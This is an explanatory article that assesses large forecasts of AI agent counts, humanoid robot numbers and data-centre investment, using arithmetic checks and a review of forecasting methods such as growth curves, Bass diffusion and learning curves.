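# How credible are large-scale forecasts of AI agents, robots and compute spending?

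## What do these forecasts claim, and what would make one credible?

The largest forecasts of the AI industry's growth concern software agents, humanoid robots and data centres. The market research firm IDC, in *Agent Adoption* (2025), projects more than 1 billion active AI agents worldwide by 2029. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, in *Humanoids* (2025), says more than 1 billion humanoid robots could be in use by 2050. The consultancy McKinsey, in *The cost of compute*, calculates that data centres will need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030.

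An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a database. Forecasters differ on which products count as agents. A humanoid robot has a human-like form and works in places designed for people, though only some definitions require legs. Data centres are buildings full of servers that train and run AI models.

### What the numbers measure

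Much of the confusion around these forecasts comes from comparing different kinds of numbers, such as shipments and installed base. Shipments are the units that makers deliver in a period, usually a year. The installed base is the number in use at one moment, which equals all units shipped so far minus those retired. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion robots is for the installed base. China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026) reports that the bank also forecasts shipments of 50,000 humanoids in China in 2026 and 446,000 in 2030, after about 13,000 worldwide in 2025.

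If robots last ten years, keeping a billion in service would take 100 million replacements a year, about 7,700 times the 2025 figure of 13,000 new robots. Dividing a billion by 13,000 gives an increase ten times as large, about 77,000-fold, because it compares all the robots in service with the number added in a single year.

Spending forecasts can mislead in the same way. McKinsey's $6.7 trillion is a running total, which the firm calls "cumulative capital outlays" in a companion article, *Beyond compute*. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to about $1.3 trillion a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates $580 billion for 2025 alone, according to Argus Media.

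Nvidia's forecasts show how easily a cumulative total can be confused with annual spending. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Forecasts $3–$4 Trillion AI Market, Driving Next Wave of Infrastructure* quotes Jensen Huang, then the chip designer's chief executive, speaking in August 2025 of scaling over five years into "a $3 trillion to $4 trillion AI infrastructure opportunity", which could be taken as a five-year total. By November, Fortune (2025) was reporting the same range as annual spending across the industry by the end of the decade. If the August figure was a total, the November figure is five times as much per year. At $3.5 trillion a year, two years of spending would exceed McKinsey's entire total.

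Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Revenue is money its customers pay it. One company's capex is often another's revenue. *What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026) reports that hyperscalers, the large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, were spending close to $700 billion a year on capex by February 2026. Part of that goes to Nvidia for chips, so adding hyperscalers' capex to Nvidia's sales counts some dollars twice. Neither figure measures how much anyone pays to use AI. Nvidia's Huang told analysts that month that "compute is revenues", reasoning that a cloud company without chips has nothing to sell. That may prove right as a prediction about demand, but it is wrong as accounting, because a company can fill a building with chips and fail to find customers for them.

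Another figure is the total addressable market, or TAM, an upper bound equal to the revenue available if every possible customer bought the product. Maliarenko describes how Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, estimated the potential market for robots by multiplying the world's roughly 4 billion workers by $10,000 each. The result is $40 trillion, about a third of world output, and the calculation uses no data about robots. Jonas's forecast of actual robot revenue in 2050, covering humanoids, robotic cabs, drones and other machines, was lower, at $25 trillion.

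The bank's humanoid figure is harder to interpret because much of the coverage doesn't distinguish a market opportunity from a sales forecast. Lokmat Times' *Humanoid will arrive sooner than expected, says Morgan Stanley* quotes a description of the underlying calculation as a "TAM [total addressable market] model", and Jonas and Zhong (2025), in *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*, describe a "$5 trillion global market opportunity". But OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* presents almost the same number, $4.7 trillion, as annual revenue.

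A prediction is what the forecaster thinks will happen, while a scenario is what would happen under stated assumptions, and its author may not think it likely. The IEA says that none of the three scenarios in its 2025 outlook is a forecast. The consultancy Roland Berger has two scenarios for sales by humanoid makers in 2035, a baseline of $300 billion and an optimistic case of $750 billion, but the introduction to its 2026 study gives only the optimistic figure, as "up to USD 750 billion". McKinsey's $6.7 trillion also depends on a choice of scenario. It combines $1.5 trillion for conventional computing with $5.2 trillion for AI, the middle of three cases that range from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion.

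Company targets are different again, because the company has some power to meet its target and a reason to announce it early. Tesla's target of selling its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, for example, has already slipped.

### Who makes the forecasts

Market research firms such as IDC sell data and predictions, often a percentage and a year, to companies that make or buy technology. For example, in its predictions for 2027 and beyond, IDC forecasts that 60% of the world's 2,000 largest companies will run most of their business processes "AI-first" by 2029, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029*. Readers usually have to pay to see how the firms reached their figures. One reseller lists a 28-page report of IDC predictions at $7,500 for a single reader.

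Investment banks write for clients who buy and sell shares. Their analysts build long-range models of a market and work out which listed companies would profit from it, so they tend to publish forecasts together with share-price targets. When Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of Chinese humanoid shipments in June 2026, it also raised its target price for Leaderdrive, which makes precision parts for robots. Clients get the full report behind the forecast of a billion humanoids, and the public gets a summary.

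Consultancies advise company executives on where to invest and publish free articles for them. These articles tend to explain more of the reasoning than a market research firm's announcement does. McKinsey's article gives its scenarios, the electrical capacity behind each, and a list of what it leaves out.

Technology executives make two very different kinds of forecast. One is guidance, a company's estimate of its own sales in the next few months. In November 2026 Nvidia expected sales of $130 billion for the following quarter, give or take 3% (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Anyone will be able to check that figure within months. The other kind is the sweeping prediction made in a speech. Andile Ngcaba, who chairs the investment firm Convergence Partners, told a conference that agents will outnumber people on the internet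 within two to three years, which he called "a view that I strongly believe in" (Malinga, 2026, *AI agents to outnumber humans online by 2029*). Strong belief doesn't explain how he reached the forecast, and listeners have nothing to check until the date arrives.

Independent research institutes are the smallest group. One of them, Epoch AI, studies trends in AI and published Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026). The paper estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. The estimate is of capacity, and the rest of the title raises the separate question of whether anyone will have work for that many agents.

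Most of these forecasters, except the institutes, do better business when their readers expect growth. Less obviously, they also borrow from one another. McKinsey's *Data center demands* has a chart of future data-centre demand that credits the market research firms Gartner and IDC, as well as Nvidia and McKinsey's own model. So if a consultancy, a market research firm and a chip company all expect steep growth, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had investigated separately.

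### Five tests

Readers cannot yet check a forecast for 2030 or 2050 against the outcome, but they can assess how well its maker has supported it. Five questions cover most of that assessment.

1. **Does the forecaster define what it counts?** Small differences in wording can move a total a long way. In the first half of 2026 China's State Grid, the national electricity network company, placed an order for 500 humanoids, 3,000 two-armed robots and 5,000 four-legged ones, as 卜 reports in *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段！大摩大幅上调中国人形机器人出货预测*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Anyone who counts the two-armed machines as humanoids turns an order for 500 into an order for 3,500.

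2. **Has anyone measured today's number?** Forecasters often express growth as a multiple, and an error in the starting figure passes straight through to the end. IDC's billion agents are 40 times its figure for 2025, which must therefore have been about 25 million. Had the true number been 10 million, the same fortyfold growth would end at 400 million.

3. **Does the forecaster disclose the method, and do the figures agree with each other?** Simple arithmetic catches a good deal. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 446,000 Chinese humanoids in 2030 goes with a compound annual growth rate (the constant yearly growth that links the first figure to the last) of 106% from 2025. Working backwards gives about 12,000 for 2025, which fits a world total of 13,000 that Chinese makers dominated. IDC's figures do less well. It expects agents in 2029 to perform 217 billion actions a day and consume 3.7 trillion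 "Tokens/Calls". A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word, so if the total means tokens, each action uses 17 of them, or roughly 13 words. That is hardly enough to state a task, let alone carry one out. Seventeen calls to other software per action would be more plausible, but an IDC presentation by Perilli (2026), *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, labels the same 3.7 trillion simply as tokens.

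4. **Could chips, power, factories and money support it?** Every agent runs on hardware that someone has to make, plug in and pay for. Li and Bye start from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory inside AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips the industry can produce. McKinsey's central case assumes 125 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity for AI between 2025 and 2030, an amount that one can hold up against plans for power stations and grid connections.

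5. **Have similar forecasts come true?** Here the distance of the date matters as much as the forecaster. In August 2025 Nvidia guided to $54 billion of sales for the quarter then under way, and it took in $57 billion. Morgan Stanley, by contrast, began 2026 with an estimate of Chinese humanoid shipments that it had raised twice by late June, the second time from 28,000 to 50,000. If a forecast for the current year can nearly double in one revision, a figure for 2050 deserves very wide margins, in both directions.

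Of these questions, the one about definition matters most, because nobody can measure, limit or later check an unspecified quantity. A forecast with a clear definition and a published method can still be badly wrong, but readers can at least find out where.

### Why the three subjects need separate verdicts

Forecasts of data-centre spending have the most reliable starting data. Listed companies report capital spending in accounts that are audited every year, and their suppliers report the matching sales. NVIDIA booked $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier. But according to Gerut, the credit-rating agency Moody's found that five large cloud companies had committed to about $662 billion of future data-centre leases that did not yet appear on their balance sheets. Capital spending forecasts still extrapolate from real payments, and the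 disagreement is about how long the growth can last.

Robots can in principle be counted as they are delivered, but deciding which ones to include takes some judgement. Morgan Stanley expects half-size machines such as the G1, from the Chinese maker Unitree, to make up about 70% of China's humanoid shipments in 2026. Their main uses are entertainment, data collection, government projects and customer-facing services. A count of robots that could replace a factory worker might reasonably leave out most of these and be less than half as large. The bigger difficulty is that the forecast is for a billion robots 24 years from now, while today's count is in the thousands.

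Forecasts of agent numbers don't even agree on what counts as an agent. A set of IDC (2025) slides headed "The 'how many agents' question" separates assistants, advisors and agents, and sorts business applications by how far agents run them. Three months later, IDC was counting "actively deployed" agents. According to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*, in July 2026 IDC turned to "daily active agents", a measure proposed by the founder of the Chinese search company Baidu that counts agents completing tasks within a business on a given day. Estimates based on chip supply instead count concurrent agents, each of which is one continuously running session of a model. A company that runs a single customer-service program in a thousand conversations at once could therefore be counted as having one agent or a thousand.

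## What methods produce these numbers?

Forecasters mostly use a few methods to project from today's count to a future one. Top-down methods start from a large total, such as the world's wages, and assume a share of it. Bottom-up methods add up countable things, such as chips produced or orders placed. A forecast may combine several methods. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion humanoids, for instance, depends on which jobs robots could do, how far prices fall and how quickly employers buy.

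### Constant growth

The simplest calculation assumes that the same percentage growth continues every year:

N(t) = N₀(1 + g)^t

Here N₀ is the number today, g is the yearly growth rate and t is the number of years. With 100,000 units today and 50% yearly growth, the formula gives about 759,000 units after five years and 2.5 billion after twenty-five.

The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate, g. At 40% a year, the five-year figure would be about 538,000, and at 60% it would be about 1.05 million, twice as high. After 25 years, the same two rates give 450 million and 12.7 billion, a 28-fold difference. Few people could claim to know a young industry's growth rate to within ten percentage points, let alone that it will hold for 25 years.

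Forecasters may have calculated a published growth rate from the first and last figures of their forecast, rather than using it to produce the forecast. If so, "106% a year" only restates the forecast and adds no evidence for it.

A forecast of unit counts can reasonably assume constant growth for two or three years if it is based on several years of real counts and the market is far from full. Beyond that, the forecaster needs some idea of where growth will stop.

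### S-curves and the missing ceiling

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off at a ceiling. The commonest version is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)e^(−rt))

K is the ceiling and r is the starting growth rate in continuous time (for 50% a year, r is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405). At any moment the growth rate is r multiplied by 1 − N/K, the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. While N is tiny compared with K, that fraction is close to 1 and the curve looks almost the same as growth at a constant rate.

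The table takes the same 100,000 units growing at 50% a year and adds a ceiling of either 10 million or 1 billion.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 billion | Ceiling of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 149,993 | 149,254 |
| 5 | 759,375 | 758,875 | 712,403 |
| 10 | 5.8 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |
| 15 | 44 million | 42 million | 8.2 million |
| 25 | 2.5 billion | 716 million | 10 million |

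After five years, the two ceilings give about 712,000 and 759,000 units, a gap of 6 or 7%, and fifth-year growth is 46% and 50%. If unit counts are only accurate to within 10%, nobody can tell which curve the industry is on. Twenty years later, one curve has flattened at about 10 million and the other has reached 716 million, 72 times as many. Early data therefore can't be used to identify the ceiling, which determines the long-range forecast.

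More accurate measurements of early growth do not necessarily show where an S-curve will level off. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) accept that three perfectly accurate measurements would determine a logistic curve, but only if growth really is logistic. They construct a family of S-curves on which growth is purely exponential until the halfway point, so even unlimited perfect data from before that point would not reveal the ceiling.

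This can happen in real markets because early buyers may differ from later ones. Today's orders for humanoids that entertain visitors or collect data are weak evidence of how many warehouse owners will want a robot in 2040.

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation. They drew five noisy measurements from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages are fairly close to 1, but a forecaster makes only one estimate and can't centre the range of allowed ceilings on the right answer, as the simulation did with its range of 0 to 2.

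The choice of S-curve also affects the forecast ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, lists several S-curves besides the logistic, including the Gompertz curve. Growth in units is fastest at half of the ceiling on a logistic curve and at about 37% of it on a Gompertz curve. So if yearly additions peak when a million units are in use, the ceiling is 2 million on a logistic curve and about 2.7 million on a Gompertz curve.

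Marketing researchers often prefer a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It divides buyers into innovators, who decide for themselves, and imitators, who follow other buyers. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, then

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

where p is the strength of innovation and q the strength of imitation. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the solution:

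F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Multiplying the share F by m, the eventual number of buyers, gives the number who have bought so far. Sales peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). The model adds an account of why people buy, but m is a ceiling like K and just as hard to estimate early on. The added detail does not always improve the fit. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), a study of home solar panels, estimated a value of p consistent with zero, in which case the Bass and logistic curves fit the data equally well.

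*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), another solar study, tests the Bass model's forecasts directly. The researchers fitted the model to 33 quarters of data and predicted the next five. Its predictions missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for their best model, which represented the choices of individual households. They attribute the Bass model's errors to the early stage of adoption, when the data had not yet formed an S-shape. Their fitted coefficients put peak sales about 24 years after the start, but they had only eight years of data.

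Bass models fitted to early sales tend to underestimate the size of the market. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) studied twelve innovations and found that each 10% rise in observed adoption went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated market size. In their simulations, under conditions like those that marketers face, the standard fitting method could put the market 20% too low. They call long-term use of such models "problematic". The survey by Langrené and colleagues mentions a more optimistic result from 2004, in which a different search procedure gave unbiased estimates from sales before the peak. But a better search procedure only finds the Bass curve that best fits the data, so it cannot help if later buyers behave differently from the early ones.

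Sandberg and colleagues describe the same bias in other fields. A fitted S-curve tends to place the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the present level. For decades, forecasters have predicted that world oil production would soon peak, but it has kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted a total of 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but the count was at least ten times that within about a year.

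The research organisation METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon, and found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 of the models and found a turning point on 6 June 2025, about five months before the newest model in their data came out. Their curve was closer to the data than METR's exponential, but they had chosen it to minimise that distance, and METR had not chosen its curve that way. When they split progress into two components, the turning point for one component moved to June 2026.

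Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot settle whether growth in AI time horizons is exponential or slowing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's chart up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, and the rise still looks exponential. A fitted turning point near the end of the data is weak evidence of a slowdown.

When a long-range forecast has a ceiling of billions of robots, the forecaster has taken that ceiling from outside the shipment data, usually from the number of workers or households, so that is the number to question. Fitting an S-curve to a few years of shipments doesn't produce a ceiling that high, and would more likely give one that is too low.

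Some ceilings come from solid outside evidence. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets the limit at the total number of passenger cars, a known figure, and estimates only the speed and timing from sales. Humanoids have no comparable fleet to replace, and software agents have no obvious limit. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) mentions researchers who fitted S-curves to patents on two-legged walking robots to estimate when the technology would saturate, but it cautions that fits made from only the beginning of a curve are too uncertain to be very useful.

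An S-curve forecast is defensible for the rest of the curve once growth has clearly slowed, or once adoption is a good part of the way to a ceiling known from independent evidence. Before then, it is little better than a forecast of constant growth, so it is also defensible for only two or three years.

### Learning curves

Learning curves predict cost. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, observed that the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed share each time total output to date doubles. As a formula:

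C(X) = C₀(X/X₀)^(−b)

X is cumulative production, C₀ is the cost when X equals X₀, and each doubling of X cuts the cost by a fraction of 1 − 2^(−b).

The forecast price of a humanoid depends heavily on the exponent. Morgan Stanley puts the cost of one robot in high-income countries at about $200,000 in 2024, falling to $50,000 by 2050. Going from the 13,000 or so robots shipped in 2025 to a billion takes about 16 doublings, so the price would fall by roughly 8% per doubling. A fall of 15% per doubling would bring it to about $14,000, close to the $15,000 that the bank thinks possible in lower-income countries. Nobody has yet produced enough humanoids to tell which rate is more accurate.

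The academic evidence on cost trends is much more encouraging than the evidence on S-curves. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assembled cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. They ignored cumulative production and assumed that costs keep changing at the recent yearly percentage rate, with random shocks that add up over time. From every possible past date, they used only the previous six years of data to forecast the years that followed, producing 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

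The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell a little more slowly than predicted, though few of the records were long enough to test this. The errors grew about as fast as the theory predicted. In the theory, the expected squared error (measured on the logarithm of cost) rises roughly in line with τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from errors in estimating the trend. With m equal to 5, a typical error at 20 years is about nine times as large as at one year.

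With a formula for the error, a forecaster can publish an honest range. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of price changes for solar panels, with prices falling about 10% a year, and they still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their 95% range for 2030 runs from just over one-eighth of the central forecast to nearly eight times it. Anyone who gives a single price for a humanoid robot in 2050, based on two or three years of sales, is claiming far more knowledge than Farmer and Lafond did.

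The test makes the method look better than it would to someone using it today, for two reasons. First, the researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not reliably fallen, including nuclear electricity. They judged this from the complete record, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. Second, they tested the method on costs, which tend to move steadily, whereas sales of a new product can jump or collapse in a year.

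*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's version on 51 products and found that it did about as well as a plain time trend. This is because, when cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of production is also a fixed percentage fall per year, so the two patterns look the same in the data. Learning curves become useful for estimating what would happen to costs if production sped up.

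Lafond and colleagues also used actual future production to forecast costs. This is common in such tests, but a real forecaster doesn't have that data. Predicting robot numbers this way is circular, because the cost depends on how many robots companies make, and the number they can sell depends on the cost. A learning curve can supply the price used in a forecast of robot numbers, but it can't predict those numbers on its own.

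Cost extrapolation is defensible for about ten years if it draws on a long record and states a range. The cost record for humanoids is so short that extrapolating even five years ahead is ambitious.

### Pricing the world's work

Labour-value sizing is the source of the very largest figures. The formula is

market = workers × yearly wage × share replaced

and the best-known example is the $40 trillion that Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley got from 4 billion workers at $10,000 each. Jonas leaves out the last term, which amounts to setting the share replaced at 100%. In the podcast where Jonas and Zhong discuss the sum, he calls it a more accurate guide to "true economic potential" than multiplying units by price. The units-and-price method gave the bank $5 trillion for humanoids, an eighth as much.

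The difference comes partly from price competition. A wage is the most that an employer would pay for a robot doing the same job, and competing makers will charge less. If a robot costs $15,000 and lasts ten years, the employer pays $1,500 a year, plus power and repairs. Replacing each of the 4 billion workers with one robot would bring the makers about $6 trillion a year, and the other $34 trillion would go to employers as savings or to their customers as lower prices. At $50,000 a robot, the makers would get $20 trillion. If one or two companies controlled the technology, they could charge more, so the method relies on an unstated assumption about how much competition there will be.

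Another problem is that most jobs combine several tasks, and a machine that can do a third of them does not save a third of the wage unless the employer can reorganise the work. Morgan Stanley's earlier model tried to deal with this. In *Almost Human* (2024), Jonas describes judging how suitable 831 types of job were for humanoids. The model projected 63 million robots in the United States in 2050, equivalent to $3 trillion of salaries, or about $48,000 per robot. That total still counts salaries rather than robot makers' revenue. A $50,000 robot that lasts ten years earns its maker $5,000 a year, about a tenth of the salary it replaces.

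Third, Jonas's calculation leaves out how long replacement would take, so the $40 trillion would be the same whether it took ten years or two hundred. According to Morgan Stanley, Jonas himself expects adoption to be slow until the mid-2030s.

Rough numbers show how much these gaps matter. If robots could do 30% of the work by value, makers could charge 40% of the wages saved, and half of the employers who could use robots had bought them, the $40 trillion would become $2.4 trillion. All three percentages are invented. The difficulty with the method is that someone has to invent them, and the published total usually leaves them out. Even the inputs that look solid are uncertain. In July 2024 Jonas put the value of the world's labour at about $30 trillion, and ten months later at $40 trillion.

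The sum could also underestimate what robots are worth, since it leaves out work that is too expensive for anyone to do today. In the podcast, Jonas talks about economies growing five or ten times larger, but warns of "a lot of false precision that could be dangerous here".

Fortune (2025) reported another Morgan Stanley estimate, that AI agents and humanoids could bring S&P 500 companies $920 billion a year in net benefits, mostly from lower payrolls. This figure covers gains to the companies buying the technology, not revenue from selling agents or robots.

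PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private companies, uses the same approach for software but gives values for more of the terms. *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026) defines the machine economy as a market in which AI agents find, buy and sell things with little or no human involvement. Yang starts from $1.4 trillion of yearly software spending and $50 trillion of pay for knowledge workers. He considers about $20 trillion (39%) of this total exposed to AI and estimates that agents carry out about 1% of the exposed work, which gives $200 billion.

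Yang's figure is far lower than Jonas's because it includes a share for what agents do now, so it describes the present. Applying the same two percentages to Jonas's $40 trillion would give about $156 billion. But Yang's estimate depends heavily on the 1% share, and he doesn't show how he got it. If the true share were 0.5%, the estimate would be $100 billion, and at 2% it would be $400 billion.

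It is also doubtful whether the $200 billion belongs to the machine economy as Yang defines it. He scored 40 agent products for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and they averaged 3.2. A product at level 3 still needs a person to approve any important action.

He separately estimates corporate spending on the models and software that agents run on at $80 billion to $100 billion in 2026. This can't simply be added to the $200 billion, because some of the money comes from the same budgets. He calls another category, trade among agents in services that don't yet exist, "incredibly difficult to size".

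As an outside check, Yang cites the startup Forsy, which estimates that agents add a net $36 billion of value a year. Forsy starts with each country's economy and narrows it to digital work, then to the tasks agents can do, then to those they already do, and finally to the share of the resulting value attributable to agents. For the United States, Forsy estimates $4.30 of value for every dollar spent on running agents. At that rate, $36 billion of value would take only about $8 billion of spending, a tenth of Yang's estimate. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that nobody has yet measured this market well.

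Labour-value sizing can give a rough picture of the current year when it uses present-day shares, as PitchBook does. Without them, there is no sound basis for tying the estimate to a particular date, because nothing in the calculation depends on time. The method is most useful as an upper limit. If a company's revenue forecast requires a large part of all the wages in the world, the forecast is probably wrong.

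### Supply counts and spending plans

A bottom-up supply count takes the scarcest ingredient and divides:

N = S / u

One method divides the total supply of an ingredient by the amount that each unit uses. Epoch AI's chip-based estimate of agent numbers uses this method. It gives a real limit on supply but leaves out demand.

The supply, S, is often fairly well known because few factories make the critical parts. The amount each agent uses, u, is usually harder to estimate. An agent running on a small, cheap model needs much less of a chip than one running on the most capable model, so the result depends heavily on which model the forecaster assumes. Efficiency improvements also change u. Supply counts are defensible for the period when production will come from factories that already exist or are under construction, which in practice is two or three years.

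For spending on data centres, analysts can add up companies' stated spending plans and include an allowance for companies that don't publish theirs. This assumes that companies will spend what they say and that no chip purchases have been counted twice. Plans for the current year are mostly reliable because contracts and building work are already under way. Plans for next year are less certain, and few companies give figures for anything later. Forecasters therefore have to model demand to produce figures for 2030. McKinsey, for example, estimates how many gigawatts of capacity customers will need and works out the cost of building them.

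### Expert panels

When forecasters have no data to extrapolate, they can ask experts. Usually each expert gives a middle estimate and a range, and the organiser combines the answers, often by taking the median. This relies on the experts' mistakes being independent enough to cancel out. Farmer and Lafond argue that the mistakes may not be independent, because experts read the same material, follow one another and sometimes have a financial interest in the result. They note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

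Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts from expert panels and from formulas against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The forecasts started from various past years, and the formulas were based on either time or cumulative production. The formulas came closer than the experts did, though nearly all forecasts by either method underestimated how far costs would fall. Although the experts were less accurate, they expressed more confidence about 2030, mostly giving narrower ranges than the formulas did.

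That result may not carry over to AI agents or humanoids. The energy formulas drew on decades of cost records. A formula has much less of an advantage with only two or three years of robot shipments to work from, and some important questions, such as whether families will accept a humanoid in the house, have no data series at all. For those questions, an expert panel is defensible however far ahead it forecasts, or nearly so, if its ranges are wide enough, and the energy study suggests widening whatever ranges the experts give.

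## How many AI agents are forecast, and what is being counted?

The two most quoted forecasts of agent numbers come from IDC. In May 2025 the firm projected 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028, but seven months later it projected only a little over 1 billion by 2029.

Microsoft paid for the first forecast. Microsoft slides posted online by NetNordic (2025), a Nordic IT company, cite it as an "IDC Info Snapshot, sponsored by Microsoft". ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* reports that Microsoft presented the number at its Build conference that same May, along with a feature that lets businesses train agents on their own documents. Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* reports that the company cited the study again when it launched Agent 365, a product for deploying and managing agents. Microsoft sells both agents and software for managing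 them, so it benefits if customers expect a very large number of agents, though this doesn't make the forecast wrong.

### What IDC's model counts

The December forecast came from a new model, which IDC calls its Agent Economics Adoption and Delivery Model. It counts "actively deployed" agents, and IDC's slide describes them as active per day. An article from IDC's Chinese branch in early 2026 sorts them into four types, according to how a company gets them:

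- In-application agents come built into software that the company already uses, such as a customer database.
- Custom-configured agents are ones that employees assemble themselves on a platform that needs little or no programming.
- Standalone agents are separate products that work across several of the company's systems.
- Bespoke agents are programs that developers write from scratch for one specialised purpose.

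All four types belong to businesses, so the count excludes the assistant on someone's phone. In-application agents are the most numerous today, but IDC expects custom-configured ones to overtake them by 2030. The forecast growth therefore depends on the type that is cheapest to create and probably easiest to forget about. IDC doesn't specify in its articles whether an agent inside a popular sales program counts once, once per customer company or once per user, and the choice could change the total by a factor of thousands.

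The December article doesn't mention the earlier figure of 1.3 billion or explain why the new one is lower. The most likely reason is the change of method. The new model adds up separate types of agent and counts only those at work on a given day, whereas the earlier figure may have included idle agents.

The cut is also larger than the two headlines suggest. The Chinese article gives 28.6 million active agents for 2025 and 2.216 billion for 2030. The December announcement implied about 25 million for 2025, but the two figures can be consistent because IDC said "over" a billion, and 40 times 28.6 million is 1.14 billion. Wallstreetcn's *From Token to DAA* (2026) gives a figure of 79.4 million for 2026. Reaching 2.216 billion from there would take growth of 130% a year. At that steady rate, there would be about 420 million agents in 2028, about two-thirds fewer than IDC previously expected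 for that year.

The 2.2 billion figure in 2026 headlines is IDC's December forecast extended by one year, not another increase in the forecast. The same projection gives roughly 960 million agents in 2029, close to the December figure. IDC published the same numbers in July 2026, and again in September in a joint report with the Chinese server maker Inspur. The one exception is an April press release, in which IDC (2026) says agent deployments will "reach the billions" by 2029, at least twice the number in its own model.

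In July, IDC presented the same figures under a new name, "daily active agents". That measure comes from Baidu's founder, Robin Li, and according to Wallstreetcn it also requires agents to generate value. Li proposed it in May 2026, months after IDC first published the figures, so IDC can't have designed its count around his definition. IDC was already counting agents per day, but it is much less clear whether it ever tested them for generating value.

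The September report also gives figures for China of 4.95 million active agents in 2026 and 197 million in 2030, according to TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). In March, IDC had forecast more than 350 million for 2031, as CnTechPost's *China's AI agent boom to drive 30-fold surge in token consumption* (2026) reports. The two forecasts are consistent if growth slows to about 80% in 2031.

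### The token figures don't add up

IDC forecasts both the number of agents and how much they will do, so the forecasts can be checked against one another. The table combines the December figures for 2029 with the Chinese article's figures for 2025 and 2030. The last two rows come from dividing these figures.

| | 2025 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 28.6 million | 1 billion | 2.2 billion |
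| Actions or tasks a year | 44 billion | 79 trillion | 415 trillion |
| Tokens a year | 500 billion | 1.35 quadrillion | 152,667 quadrillion |
| Actions per agent per day | 4 | 217 | 513 |
| Tokens per action | 11 | 17 | 368,000 |

The first two rows grow steeply but smoothly, while the token row jumps between 2029 and 2030. Over that year the number of agents roughly doubles, actions grow fivefold and tokens grow 113,000-fold.

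The 2029 figure is the easiest to test, because companies now disclose how many tokens they process. IDC's slide forecasts that the world's business agents will consume 3.7 trillion tokens a day, or 3,700 per agent. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said customers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its model interfaces (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). At that rate, Google processes IDC's daily world total for 2029 in less than two hours. Yang puts Google's total even higher, at 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, or about 100 trillion a day. China as a whole was using more than 140 trillion a day in March, according to CnTechPost's article on an IDC report, *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026).

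The research firm Exponential View estimates in *The State of the AI Economy* that the world uses more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1 quadrillion a day. That total includes tokens used to chat with models and summarise documents, as well as those used by agents. For IDC's figure of 3.7 trillion a day to be right, business agents in 2029 would have to use less than 0.4% of today's total.

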